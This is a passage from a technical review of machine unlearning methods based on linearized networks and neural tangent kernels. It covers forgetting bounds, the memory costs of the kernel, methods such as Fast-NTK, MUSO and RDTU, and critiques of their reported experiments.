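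Minimizing q is almost the same as continuing to train on the retain set, except that continued training also estimates g_r from batches instead of computing it in full. Continued training failed as a baseline in the 2020 experiments on ordinary networks, but here the retained loss has only one minimum, so further training must approach the retrained weights. When Golatkar and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of steps, computing g_r in full left less information about the forgotten data and gave a lower test error.

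Because SGD stops short of the exact minimum, the method adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every user weight. The paper is inconsistent about whether this standard deviation is σ or σ². The bound below uses σ.

### The bound for repeated requests

Suppose the operator handles a series of requests, each for a share r of the data, with τ steps of SGD per request and batches of B examples. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the information left in the weights about all the forgotten data is at most

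[γ^τ c₀ (c₁ r²/σ² + k) + c₂/(Bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + α)γ^τ].

Here k is the number of user weights, c₀, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and α is a small positive number from the proof. The rate γ is 1 − μ²/β², where β is the largest curvature of the loss.

| Term | Where the information comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| γ^τ | The minimization of q is unfinished | More steps, stronger weight decay |
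| c₁r²/σ² | Each request moves the minimum, by a distance proportional to r | Smaller requests, more noise |
| k | The next minimization starts from weights that still contain the last request's noise | More steps |
| c₂/(Bσ²) | Random batches keep SGD from settling at the minimum | Larger batches, more noise |
| 1 − (1 + α)γ^τ | Errors carry over from earlier requests | More steps |

The error bound does not depend on the number of requests, because each minimization shrinks the old error before the new request adds its own, so the total levels off. For example, if each minimization halves the old squared error and each request adds 1, the total never exceeds 2. If each minimization removes only a tenth of the old squared error, the limit is 10. The proof assumes that at least half of the data remains.

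The bound is probably far too loose to certify a real deletion. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, measured the curvature of the loss for one pretrained network and found that the largest value was 1,482 times the smallest. If β/μ were that large, halving γ^τ would take about 1.5 million steps, whereas three passes over 15,000 images in batches of 64 take about 700. The bound would then exceed a million nats for a network with a million user weights. It is more useful as a guide to what makes forgetting easier.

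### Tests on six image collections

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. The user data came from six datasets: Caltech-256 (everyday objects), MIT-67 (indoor scenes), Stanford Dogs, CUB-200 (birds), FGVC Aircrafts and CIFAR-10. They unlearned 10% of the training images in ten requests of 1% each.

Each request needed two or three passes over the data, while retraining took 50 epochs, or 16 to 25 times as many. For the readout functions, the method used three passes on some datasets and four on others. It matched retraining on the errors, relearn time, activation distance and membership attack. The original model and one with Fisher noise did not, and they differed most in relearn time. The results appear as plots, and the comparison does not include the 2020 kernel step.

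These tests compare the model after forgetting with a linearized model retrained on the retain set, with the user weights starting at zero. A match shows that the forgetting step works on this kind of model, but not that the model is as accurate as an ordinary network. The forgetting tests also used stronger weight decay, which may have made those models somewhat less accurate than the paper's accuracy comparison suggests.

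In the dog experiment, pretraining had probably already used many of the images to be forgotten, because the photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet. The step can remove the effect of these images on the user weights but not on the core weights.

The choice of core data involves the same trade-off. For birds and aircraft, Golatkar and colleagues treated a random 30% of the training images as core data and pretrained on them as well as on ImageNet. On aircraft, this lowered the test error and left less information after forgetting than pretraining on ImageNet alone. But removing any of those core images later would require retraining the core weights, and then the user weights too, because f0 and J depend on the core weights.

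The guarantee also doesn't cover networks already fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Golatkar and colleagues describe efficient data removal from such networks as an unsolved problem.

### Making linearized networks accurate

Simply linearizing a pretrained ResNet-50 gives a classifier only slightly better than one made by retraining just the last layer. Achille and colleagues narrowed the gap to ordinary fine-tuning with three changes, and they call the resulting method linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF).

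Replacing cross-entropy with squared loss was the change with the largest effect. An ordinary network has normalization layers that keep its outputs within bounds, but a linearized one adds up contributions from tens of millions of weights. Its outputs can become so large that the class probabilities reach 0 or 1 and the gradients vanish. Squared loss pulls the outputs toward fixed targets.

They also used an approximation called K-FAC to adjust the size of the training steps to the curvature in each direction. As an ordinary network trains, it tends to move to regions where curvature is more even. In one network, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature fell from 1,482 to 180. A linearized network with squared loss has fixed curvature, so directions with little curvature stay slow to train unless the algorithm compensates.

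Replacing ReLU with Leaky ReLU gave the smallest improvement. ReLU, the usual activation function, outputs zero for any negative input, so its derivative there is zero. In a linearized network, this derivative stays fixed at its value at w0, so a unit that is inactive on an image at w0 can't learn from that image. Leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, which lets some of the gradient through.

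The table gives test errors for ResNet-50.

| Data set | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Plain linearization | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.7% |
| MIT-67 | 20.5% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| CUB-200 | 19.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 29.2% |
| Aircrafts | 14.5% | 34.5% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 47.3% |

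LQF nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning on objects and scenes, which resemble the ImageNet photographs. On aircraft and cars, its error is more than twice as high. These tasks require distinctions that the network did not learn in pretraining, and a first-order expansion around the pretrained weights can't represent a large enough change. A different way of pooling the last layer's features cut LQF's error to 17.1% on birds and 16.3% on cars, but its error on aircraft was still 29.2%. With only a few training images per class, LQF usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

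These figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the mixed-privacy models. Those models also used squared loss and Leaky ReLU, but were trained with plain SGD and had the extra core data for birds and aircraft.

### Linearized transformers

*Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) extended linearization to transformers, whose attention layers mix information from different parts of an image. It derived the Jacobian-vector product for each type of layer, so the linearized network still needs only one modified pass. On seven image collections, linearizing the last attention block of a large vision transformer gave an average accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 85.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same block and 81.6% for training only the classifier on top. Accuracy was again weak on aircraft, at 62.2% compared with 69.9% for ordinary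 fine-tuning. Predictions took 0.065 seconds per image instead of 0.021, though Liu and colleagues expect larger batches to be faster.

Linearity also allows a different method of forgetting, which, like SISA, splits the data into shards and trains separate user weights on each. SISA has to run all its models to make a prediction, but averaging the weights of linearized models gives a single model whose output is exactly the average of theirs.

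The three-weight network shows why this requires linearity. With b = 0, the settings (u, v) = (2, 2) and (1, 4) both give an output of 4 at x = 1, but their average, (1.5, 3), gives 4.5. In the network linearized around (1, 2), all three settings give 4.

To forget an example, the operator subtracts the weights of the shard that contains it and averages the rest. This is exact and takes almost no computation, but splitting the data reduces accuracy from the start. The table gives averages over the seven collections.

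| Number of shards | Linearized, weights averaged | Nonlinear, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 72.2% |
| 25 | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 75.7% | 62.2% |

With 50 shards, dropping half of them lowered accuracy by another 4.0 points, and accuracy was on average 11 points higher than SISA's. But forgetting any example this way means discarding its whole shard, and about 34 requests to forget single images chosen at random would be enough to affect half of the 50 shards. Liu and colleagues therefore also retrain the affected shard without the forgotten examples, which is up to 50 times faster than retraining on all the data. Forgetting half of the data with this retraining lowered accuracy by 6.2 points.

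### Forgetting without the retain set

The mixed-privacy method still needs the retain set to compute g_r and H_r. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) try to unlearn without that data. At the minimum of the full loss, the forget set alone is enough to compute g_r, so only H_r is unknown.

The method estimates H_r by moving the trained weights in many small random directions. A movement δ changes the retained loss by about g_rᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_r δ, so measuring enough of these changes would determine H_r. Measuring them requires the retain set, which is unavailable, so the method uses the change in the loss on the forget set instead. It then looks for the matrix without negative eigenvalues that best fits the measurements.

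With this substitution and squared loss, a movement δ changes the forget loss by g_fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ, where g_f and H_f are the loss's gradient and Hessian. Random movements are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the gradient terms average out. With enough movements, the best fit is H_f, which an operator could compute directly from the forget set.

The method should therefore work when the forget set is a random sample of the data and H_f, after scaling for the number of examples, is close to H_r. It can fail when the forgotten examples are unusual. In the one-weight least-squares model, the forgotten example has a curvature of 1 and the two retained examples have a total curvature of 5. Doubling the forgotten example's curvature gives an estimate of 2 for the retained curvature, so the step is −3.5/2 = −1.75 instead of −3.5/5 = −0.7.

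Ahmed and colleagues bound the error in the estimated Hessian, but their proof has a gap. They minimize an upper and a lower bound on the fitting error and assume that the true minimizer lies between the minimizers of the two bounds, which does not follow in general.

The experiments used random forget sets, which are the favourable case. With a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 features, the method matched retraining when it forgot 5% of the data. At 10%, test accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% for retraining, and at 15% it was 59%, compared with 73%. Four other methods that use only the forget set reached 52% or less at 10%. Using more random movements improved accuracy at 10%, from 57% with 250 movements to 72% with 1,000.

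They also tested mixed-linear networks, linearizing the last few layers of ResNet-18 and forgetting 15% of the data. The table compares their accuracy with that of retrained networks.

| Data set | Test, retrained | Test, source-free | Forget set, retrained | Forget set, source-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 84.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 61.4% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 73.6% | 70.1% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
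| Caltech-256 | 60.3% | 58.4% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

Accuracy on the forget set is within about a point of the retrained model's, and test accuracy is 1.7 to 3.5 points lower. Ahmed and colleagues do not report the original model's accuracy on the forget set, so it is unclear how much the step had to remove. The Newton step with the full retain set also fell short of the retrained model's test accuracy, by 4.6 points on Stanford Dogs. That step is exact in theory, so the gap must come from incomplete training, an approximate calculation of the step or the added noise.

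*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces the missing data with a surrogate data set and also applies the idea to mixed-linear networks. In one test, the model learned handwritten digits from MNIST, and the surrogate was USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The forget set then no longer has to resemble the retain set, but the operator has to find a surrogate that does.

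## The cost of the kernel, and applying it to few parameters

Training a linearized network from the start avoids having to build the kernel matrix Θ_rr. For a network fine-tuned in the usual way, the forgetting step requires both this matrix and the Jacobian, which soon become too large for the memory of any ordinary computer.

### Memory and time

With N examples, C outputs per example and P weights, the Jacobian has N·C·P entries and the kernel has (N·C)². The table gives their sizes for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, assuming four bytes per entry.

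| Training data | Kernel rows | Kernel | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, 5 outputs | 2,500 | 25 MB | 110 GB |
| 1,000 images, 5 outputs | 5,000 | 100 MB | 220 GB |
| 5,000 images, 10 outputs | 50,000 | 10 GB | 2.2 TB |
| All 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 outputs | 500,000 | 1 TB | 22 TB |

Doubling the number of examples or outputs doubles the size of the Jacobian and quadruples the size of the kernel, while adding weights enlarges only the Jacobian. Going from five classes to ten, with the same number of images in each, doubles both the examples and the outputs, which makes the kernel 16 times as large.

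Computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network per row. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) explains that standard software can multiply Jᵀ by any vector v without forming J, and that a v with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere picks out one row. The Jacobian for all of CIFAR-10 would need 500,000 passes, about as many as ten epochs of training. The inner products take far more work. Each kernel entry needs P multiplications, so the whole kernel needs about 7 × 10¹³ for the 500 images and 3 × 10¹⁸ for all of CIFAR-10, or half that if the program uses the kernel's symmetry.

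A program can compute the Jacobian in blocks of 100 rows, which take 4.4 GB each, and fill in the kernel block by block, so it never has to hold the whole Jacobian at once. For 2,500 rows, it computes each row 13 times on average. The final weight change is a weighted sum of Jacobian rows, so it needs only one more backward pass over the data. But the whole kernel still has to fit in memory.

Golatkar and colleagues said the main limitation of their method was computation, and called it "not yet scalable to production level". They attributed this to the matrix P, which they said needs memory proportional to the square of the number of retained rows. That estimate is correct for Θ_rr, but P would be far larger if it were formed explicitly. The estimate also omits the Jacobian, which for ResNet-18 is more than 4,000 times the size of the kernel.

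Later papers report similar limits. According to *MUSO*, kernel-matrix unlearning is typically viable only for a few hundred examples. *The Unseen Threat* used the kernel method on 1,000 images but not in its experiments on the full CIFAR-10 or on 100 classes of ImageNet. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the kernel of a ResNet-50 on all 1.3 million ImageNet images would require at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and 1.69 × 10¹² entries. That counts one entry per pair of images, but the forgetting step needs one per pair of outputs, which is a million times as many with 1,000 classes.

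One way to save memory is to use a separate kernel for each class, as Mahowald and colleagues do for prediction. For CIFAR-10, ten such kernels would take 100 GB instead of 1 TB. But each class then gets its own solution for the weights, and these solutions do not combine into one change for the layers that all classes share.

### Fine-tuning only a few weights

Li and colleagues instead reduce P, the number of parameters. Their method, Fast-NTK, fine-tunes only a small part of a pretrained network. The forget set can have affected only the tuned weights, so the kernel step needs gradients only for them.

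In convolutional networks, the tuned parameters are those of the batch normalization layers, which have a scale and a shift for each channel. A convolution with 64 input channels and 3 × 3 filters has 576 weights per output channel, compared with two normalization parameters. In vision transformers, the tuned parameters are prompts, which are learned vectors added to the keys and values of the attention layers. The tuned parameters make up 0.05% to 4.88% of all weights. In the transformers, this share rises with the number of classes, which suggests that it includes the output layer.

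For 5,000 images with ten outputs, the full Jacobian of an 88-million-weight transformer would take 17.6 TB. Using only 0.05% of the weights reduces this to about 9 GB. The kernel has as many rows as before, so it still takes 10 GB.

Li and colleagues took networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and fine-tuned them on up to 500 images per class from CIFAR-10, or on 20 or 50 classes of ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of ImageNet objects, such as drawings and sculptures. In every experiment, the forget set was one whole class. As noted earlier, the printed formula has Θ_ff⁻¹ where the matrix dimensions require Θ_rr⁻¹.

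### Accuracy compared with retraining

The table shows accuracy on the retain set and on a hold-out set of unseen images, averaged over five runs. "Random labels" is a baseline that trains the model to give random answers on the forget set. The CIFAR-10 results use 500 images per class, and the ImageNet-R results use 20 classes with 50 images each.

| Network and data | Retain, retrained | Retain, Fast-NTK | Retain, random labels | Hold-out, retrained | Hold-out, Fast-NTK | Hold-out, random labels |
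|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 66.9% | 71.8% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 61.2% |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet-R | 87.8% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-R | 37.5% | 40.8% | 23.6% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

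Li and colleagues claim "negligible or no accuracy degradation" on the retain set compared with retraining. This is fair for ViT-Small, which stayed within about two percentage points of the retrained model in every setting, but not accurate for the convolutional networks. MobileNetV2 lost 4.5 to 5.8 points and ResNet-110 lost 2.1 to 3.4, depending on the number of images.

The ViT-Base results on ImageNet-R are further from retraining. Fast-NTK raised retain accuracy above the retrained model's but lowered hold-out accuracy by seven points. Before unlearning, ViT-Base was only 36.8% accurate on the retain set, while the smaller ViT-Small reached 87.6%. ViT-Base had evidently not learned the task well, so its results are weak evidence about unlearning in a large network that has learned its task.

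### Forgetting a whole class is an easy test

A model retrained without a class never predicts it, so the target accuracy on the forget set is zero. Training with random labels and raising the loss on the forget set both reached zero in every setting. Fast-NTK also reached zero or close to it, but this can't show that it removes information better than these crude methods do.

Relearning times don't distinguish the methods either. The random-label networks relearned the class within two epochs of the retrained model's time wherever the researchers could measure it. In four of the five ViT-Base settings, no network, including the retrained one, relearned the class within the 100-epoch limit.

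Fast-NTK's clearest advantage is on the retain set, where it beat random labels by 14 points with MobileNetV2. On the hold-out set, its lead was under a point in four of the six rows above, and with ResNet-110 it was slightly behind. The random-label result for MobileNetV2 is odd. A tenth of the hold-out images should belong to the forgotten class, so 69.3% overall means about 77% on the other nine classes, well above the same network's 66.9% on its training images.

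Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much information about the forgotten class the pretrained networks already contained. They froze each network and trained a new output layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one. On ImageNet-R, pretrained ViT-Base networks then classified the forgotten class almost perfectly, and randomly initialized ones reached 15% to 49% accuracy on it. After Fast-NTK, accuracy was 0% to 2.5%, which they took as evidence that the information was gone. But Fast-NTK leaves nearly all the pretrained weights unchanged, so a newly trained output layer should do at least as well as it does on random features. A score near zero suggests that the new layer did not learn the forgotten class. They also did not compare the results with a retrained network.

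The Fast-NTK experiments did not include forgetting scattered examples, a membership inference attack, the original kernel method, or measurements of time and memory. It is therefore unclear how much the restriction to a few weights weakens forgetting, or whether Fast-NTK was faster than retraining the same few weights. *The Unseen Threat*, a later paper that shares two authors with Fast-NTK, does not include the method in its comparison.

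### When the kernel has more rows than weights

Tuning few weights creates another problem, because Θ_rr has no inverse if it has more rows than there are tuned weights. The next table gives estimates of the row count and the number of tuned weights, based on the network sizes and the rounded percentages in the paper.

| Network and data | Tuned weights | Rows for the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | 9,000 | 9,000 |
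| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, 500 images per class | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10, 500 images per class | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10, 500 images per class | 44,000 | 45,000 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet-R, 20 classes of 50 images | 14,000 | 19,000 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-R, 20 classes of 50 images | 53,000 | 19,000 |

For ResNet-110 with 500 images per class, at least 36,000 of the kernel's 45,000 eigenvalues are zero. The published formula has no ridge term, so nobody could have evaluated it exactly in this setting.

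Replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse would not help. In the one-weight model from earlier, the retained examples (1, 1) and (2, 4) have gradients 1 and 2. Their kernel has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are multiples of each other, so it has no inverse. With the pseudoinverse, P is zero because any change to the weight would change the retained outputs. The formula then gives a step of zero, although the correct step is −0.7. With a ridge of 0.01, the formula gives −0.699.

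A better solution is to use the matrix J_rᵀJ_r + λI, which has one row and column per tuned weight. By the push-through identity, it gives the same end point as the kernel with a ridge. For ResNet-110 it takes about 320 MB, compared with 8.1 GB for the kernel, and its size doesn't depend on the number of images. An operator could also store JᵀJ and Jᵀe after training, subtract the forget set's contribution and solve again without using the retain set, as in exact unlearning for ridge regression. Li and colleagues did not test this version. On a real network it would still depend on the linear approximation.

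*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) does solve for the weights directly. Its models are knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a vector for each entity and relation and use these vectors to score facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A fact's score depends on only three vectors, so almost all of the Jacobian is zero, and the method changes only the vectors of entities in the forgotten facts. It predicts how later training on new facts would bring back the forgotten ones, then chooses an edit that this training would reverse less. On one standard graph, forgotten facts still recovered more than in a retrained model, but the excess was 46% to 63% smaller than with the strongest existing method for such graphs.

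Fazel and colleagues faced the same rank problem. If the facts used for the prediction cover every direction in which an entity's vector can move, the predicted training undoes almost any edit, leaving the method with almost no gradient to follow. They therefore limit the number of facts per entity in each prediction.

### Compressing the gradients

Random projection keeps all the weights but compresses each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. Mahowald and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which k > 8 ln(n)/ε² is enough to preserve all squared distances among n vectors to within a fraction ε. For the 500,000 gradients of CIFAR-10 and an error of 10%, k is about 10,500, which shrinks the Jacobian of ResNet-18 from 22 TB to 21 GB.

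The random matrix can itself be too large to store. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a method for tracing a model's outputs to its training examples, gives an example with 300 million weights and 1,024 dimensions, where the matrix would take more than 1 TB. Its software avoids storing the matrix by generating the random numbers as needed.

Accurate kernel entries do not guarantee an accurate inverse. With k = 10,500, the compressed kernel still has 500,000 rows but a rank of at most 10,500, so it has no inverse. TRAK inverts the k × k matrix instead. *DsDm* (2024) did this for a language model with 125 million weights, using 16,384 dimensions and averaging over four trained models. A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix takes about 1 GB.

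*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) applied this kind of compressed kernel to unlearning. One way it predicts a retrained model's outputs is with TRAK, using gradients from 300 model checkpoints compressed to 16,328 dimensions. Its main results use a method that takes more compute, training 20,000 models on random halves of the data, though 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. The operator can do this training before any deletion request arrives, but it makes sense only if there will be many requests.

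Li and colleagues also mention sketching, another form of compression, and cite *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features* (Zandieh, Han and colleagues, 2021), which speeds up computation with the infinite-width kernel. That kernel contains no information about a particular network's pretrained weights or how to change them, so it can't replace the finite kernel in the forgetting step.

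### Keeping only the largest eigenvalues

Mahowald and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the kernel. They computed per-class kernels for a ResNet-18 on 500 synthetic images that summarize ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In each class, 31 to 41 eigenvectors accounted for 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. After compressing the gradients further, they reached 76% accuracy with five synthetic gradients. Together, the steps reduced time and storage up to about 100,000-fold.

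They did not apply this to unlearning, where the small eigenvalues matter more. The two near-duplicate examples in the earlier discussion of ridges had gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and labels 1 and 3. The larger eigenvalue of their kernel makes up 99.8% of the sum of both eigenvalues. But a kernel that keeps only this eigenvalue predicts about 2 for both examples, so it can't describe a network that has memorized the two different labels. The examples that most need forgetting are often unusual ones like these. Synthetic images add another difficulty, because each can combine information from many real images, including those in the forget set.

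Li and colleagues leave low-rank kernels to future work. Golatkar and colleagues suggest building up the projection P incrementally to avoid storing the enormous full matrix. An exact version must still store a set of directions that spans all the retained gradients, which takes as much memory as J_r.

### Solving without storing a matrix

The conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large linear systems, needs only the product of the kernel and a vector. A program can compute this product by multiplying the vector by Jᵀ in a backward pass over the data and then by J in a forward pass, which together take about as much computation as an epoch of training. It can then solve for the weights with and without the forget set and take their difference as the step, without computing the kernel blocks.

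*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows how much memory this kind of calculation saves, though it uses the Hessian and isn't about unlearning. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, storing the full Hessian would take about 1.9 petabytes. Computing its products with 64 vectors at a time took 5.6 GB, and each product took about a second.

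The main obstacle is then time. If the kernel's largest eigenvalue is 10,000 times the ridge, the standard bound implies that reducing the error to 1% takes at most about 265 products. The step needs two such solutions, which could take longer than retraining. But the bound is a worst case, and a less accurate solution may be good enough, as in the linearized networks where a few passes of stochastic gradient descent replaced an exact solution.

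For language models, *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) keeps the idea behind P but applies it to one layer at a time. It trains small added matrices, as LoRA does, but first removes the part of each layer's input that is typical of retained text. Retained inputs then barely activate the added matrices, while forgotten ones still can. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the projection takes only 67 MB. This layer-by-layer constraint is stricter than P, which allows changes in different layers to cancel out. The method also trains the model toward chosen responses rather than taking a closed-form step, and those responses may differ from a retrained model's.

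## Kernels as a source of targets and analysis for gradient-based unlearning

The kernel formula predicts what a retrained model would output on the forget set. An operator can train the original model toward that prediction with gradient descent instead of taking the closed-form step. This adjusts the real network rather than its linearization, and a rough approximation of the kernel may be enough to set the target.

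### Labels that lead to the retrained weights

Many methods train on random wrong labels for the forget set. *MUSO* instead derives the labels that would give the correct result in a linear model with more weights than examples. In the notation used here, they are

f0 + J_f (I − P)(w(all) − w0),

where f0 is the starting output on the forget set and P is the projection from the kernel step. The shorter form of that step gives w(retain) = w0 + (I − P)(w(all) − w0), so these labels are simply the retrained model's predictions.

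Fitting these targets also recovers the retrained weights. Gradient descent only reaches weights that differ from w0 by a combination of the training gradients. The retrained weights have this form, and if the kernel is invertible, only one combination fits a given set of labels. In the two-weight example, the original weights are (1, 2) and the retrained ones are (1, 0), which output 1 on the forget example. Training with that label ends at (1, 0). Using a label of −1 to try to forget more thoroughly leads to (1, −2), which is as far from the retrained weights as the original weights are.

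The proof uses the same block inverse as the kernel paper, but *MUSO* gives the difference between the retrained and original weights with the correct signs.

The linear experiment used 600 images of the digits 3 and 7 and 5,000 fixed random features. Using the derived labels to forget 200 random images cut the average squared distance from the retrained weights from 0.0485 to 0.0002. Using random labels raised it to 0.0501 and lowered test accuracy to 84.8%, compared with 92.6% for retraining. Accuracy on the forget set with random labels was still 94.2%, almost the same as the retrained model's 93.9%, partly because training was stopped based on that accuracy.

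For real networks, *MUSO* treats the last layer as the linear model and the output of the earlier layers as its features. Those features change during training, so the algorithm alternates between computing new labels, using a random fifth of the data to estimate the projection, and training on the retain set and the relabelled forget set. It requires the retain set and the last layer's starting weights, but not the kernel of the whole network.

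The linear theory explains little about this version. A last layer typically has a few hundred features, far fewer than the number of retained images. If the retained features span the feature space, P is zero, and the formula returns the original labels for a model that fits its data. The networks did forget in the experiments, so either the retained features did not span the space or the forgetting came from something the theorem does not cover.

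The table shows results for ResNet-18. CIFAR-20 groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader classes, so a subclass such as rockets is only part of one of these classes. The target attack score is the retrained model's score.

| Forget set | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, MUSO | Attack score, retrained | Attack score, MUSO | Attack score, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0% | 16.0 | 20.2 | 9.1 |
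| Rocket subclass, CIFAR-20 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 21.4 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Sea subclass, CIFAR-20 | 82.4% | 88.8% | 59.1 | 55.9 | 0.04 |
| Random 1%, CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 76.2% | 55.4 | 19.7 | 10.3 |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-100 | 74.7% | 73.1% | 54.6 | 18.3 | 4.0 |

The method's results were close to those of retraining when forgetting classes and subclasses. When forgetting random images, it matched retraining's forget accuracy, but its attack score differed by about 36 points. The comparison did not include the kernel step.

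### Target forecasts for time series

Random labels suit forecasting even less, because a forecast can take any value. RDTU, the method in the forecasting study by Shi and colleagues, builds its targets from the kernel in four stages:

1. Find every training example that contains a deleted reading. If a model uses 24 hourly readings to predict the next one, each reading can appear in 25 examples.
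2. Predict the affected values by kernel regression on the retained examples. A Nyström approximation, which represents the kernel through a sample of examples, avoids building the full matrix.
3. Add a correction from a small diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into data. It learns the differences between the original network's forecasts and those of a kernel predictor fitted to all the data.
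4. Fine-tune the original network toward the corrected forecasts while also training it on retained examples.

For forecasts one step ahead, RDTU was two to six times as fast as retraining, and it was the only method tested that brought the model closer to the retrained one on all four data sets. On the brain-signal data, a version of SCRUB widened the gap to the retrained model from 5.2% to 19.0%. But for forecasts six steps ahead on the same data, RDTU's gap was 11.0%, slightly above the original model's 10.7%. At six steps, RDTU was also only about 1.3 times as fast as retraining on the air-quality data and 1.5 times as fast on the road-traffic data.

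The correction could bring back some of what the kernel removes, because the differences it learns come from examples that the original network trained on and can include memorized details. Shi and colleagues assume that the pattern of differences stays the same after a small deletion. They also suggest training the diffusion model once and reusing it, but that model was trained on the forget set, so reusing it would retain some of the deleted data's influence.

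The results may also be better than an operator could achieve, because Shi and colleagues chose the balance between forgetting and retention separately for each data set, partly by measuring the distance from the retrained model, which an operator wouldn't have. They describe RDTU as approximate, with no formal guarantee of erasure.

### The smallest model that fits the retain set

Block and colleagues, whose target is the smallest model that fits the retain set, use the linear theory to choose directions instead of labels. Their algorithm, MinNorm-OG, alternates between two updates on batches of retained data. One is

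w ← w − P w / (1 + λ),

where P comes from the gradients of a few examples in the batch and λ penalizes large changes. The other is an ordinary gradient step on the retained loss, which repairs any damage to the fit.

The kernel step instead subtracts P(w − w0), which removes only changes made during training, whereas MinNorm-OG can also remove weights that were there before. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). Training on both examples still ends at (1, 2), but retraining ends at (1, 1). The kernel step reaches (1, 1), while MinNorm-OG moves toward (1, 0). In a pretrained network, MinNorm-OG could therefore erase useful knowledge that came from neither the retain set nor the forget set.

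When P comes from only a few gradients, it leaves almost all of a large network's weight vector unchanged. The first update then acts like weight decay in every direction except those the few examples depend on. This requires only a sample of the retain set, not a kernel over all of it.

The theorems cover simpler cases than the algorithm does. For networks of several linear layers, Block and colleagues prove that the method finds the smallest overall linear map if it freezes every layer except the first. For two-layer networks with nonlinear units, they freeze the first layer and prove that the result fits the retain set with no more active units than there are retained examples, though it may not be the smallest such network.

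MinNorm-OG was tested in experiments designed so that the correct behaviour is known. In one, a small network learned a sine curve from the retain set, while the forget set pulled it toward a constant value of 1.5. After 1,000 epochs of unlearning, MinNorm-OG's largest error was 0.84, compared with 1.58 for continued training on the retain set. An error of 0.84 is still large for a curve that runs between −1 and 1.

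In another test, colour predicted the digit perfectly in the retain set but not in the full data, so a retrained model should classify by colour. With access to 1% of the retain set, MinNorm-OG reached 100% accuracy on labels based on colour in five epochs. SCRUB reached 80% in that time and 100% after ten epochs. These tests show that the method can remove a broad pattern, but they don't measure how well it makes a deep network forget individual photographs.

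### Predicting when forgotten facts return

The kernel can also predict how later training will change an unlearned model. Fazel and colleagues study this for knowledge-graph embeddings. If unlearning changes the outputs on examples that appear in later training, that training will push the outputs back and may also restore the forgotten facts.

Let J and Θ now be the Jacobian and kernel of the later training examples, and r the amount by which unlearning changed their outputs. The predicted weight change is

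−Jᵀ(Θ + σI)⁻¹ r,

where the ridge σ stands for the limited length of training. Along a direction with kernel eigenvalue θ, a fraction σ/(θ + σ) of the unlearning change survives. Changes perpendicular to all the later gradients survive completely.

In the two-weight example, each of three changes to the weights (1, 2) lowers the output on the forget example from 3 to 1. The table shows the prediction for further training on the retain example with σ = 0.1.

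| Change to the weights | Forget output after unlearning | Forget output after further training |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 1 | 2.82 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.91 |
| (0, −2) | 1 | 1 |

P protects the last change, the kernel step, from further training on the retain set, but not from training on new data. A new example with gradient (0, 1) and label 2 would raise the second weight again, and so raise the output on the forget example. The same would happen to the retrained model, which could predict the forgotten label after training on the new example. Fazel and colleagues therefore count a fact's return as leakage only to the extent that it exceeds the return in a retrained model given the same later training.

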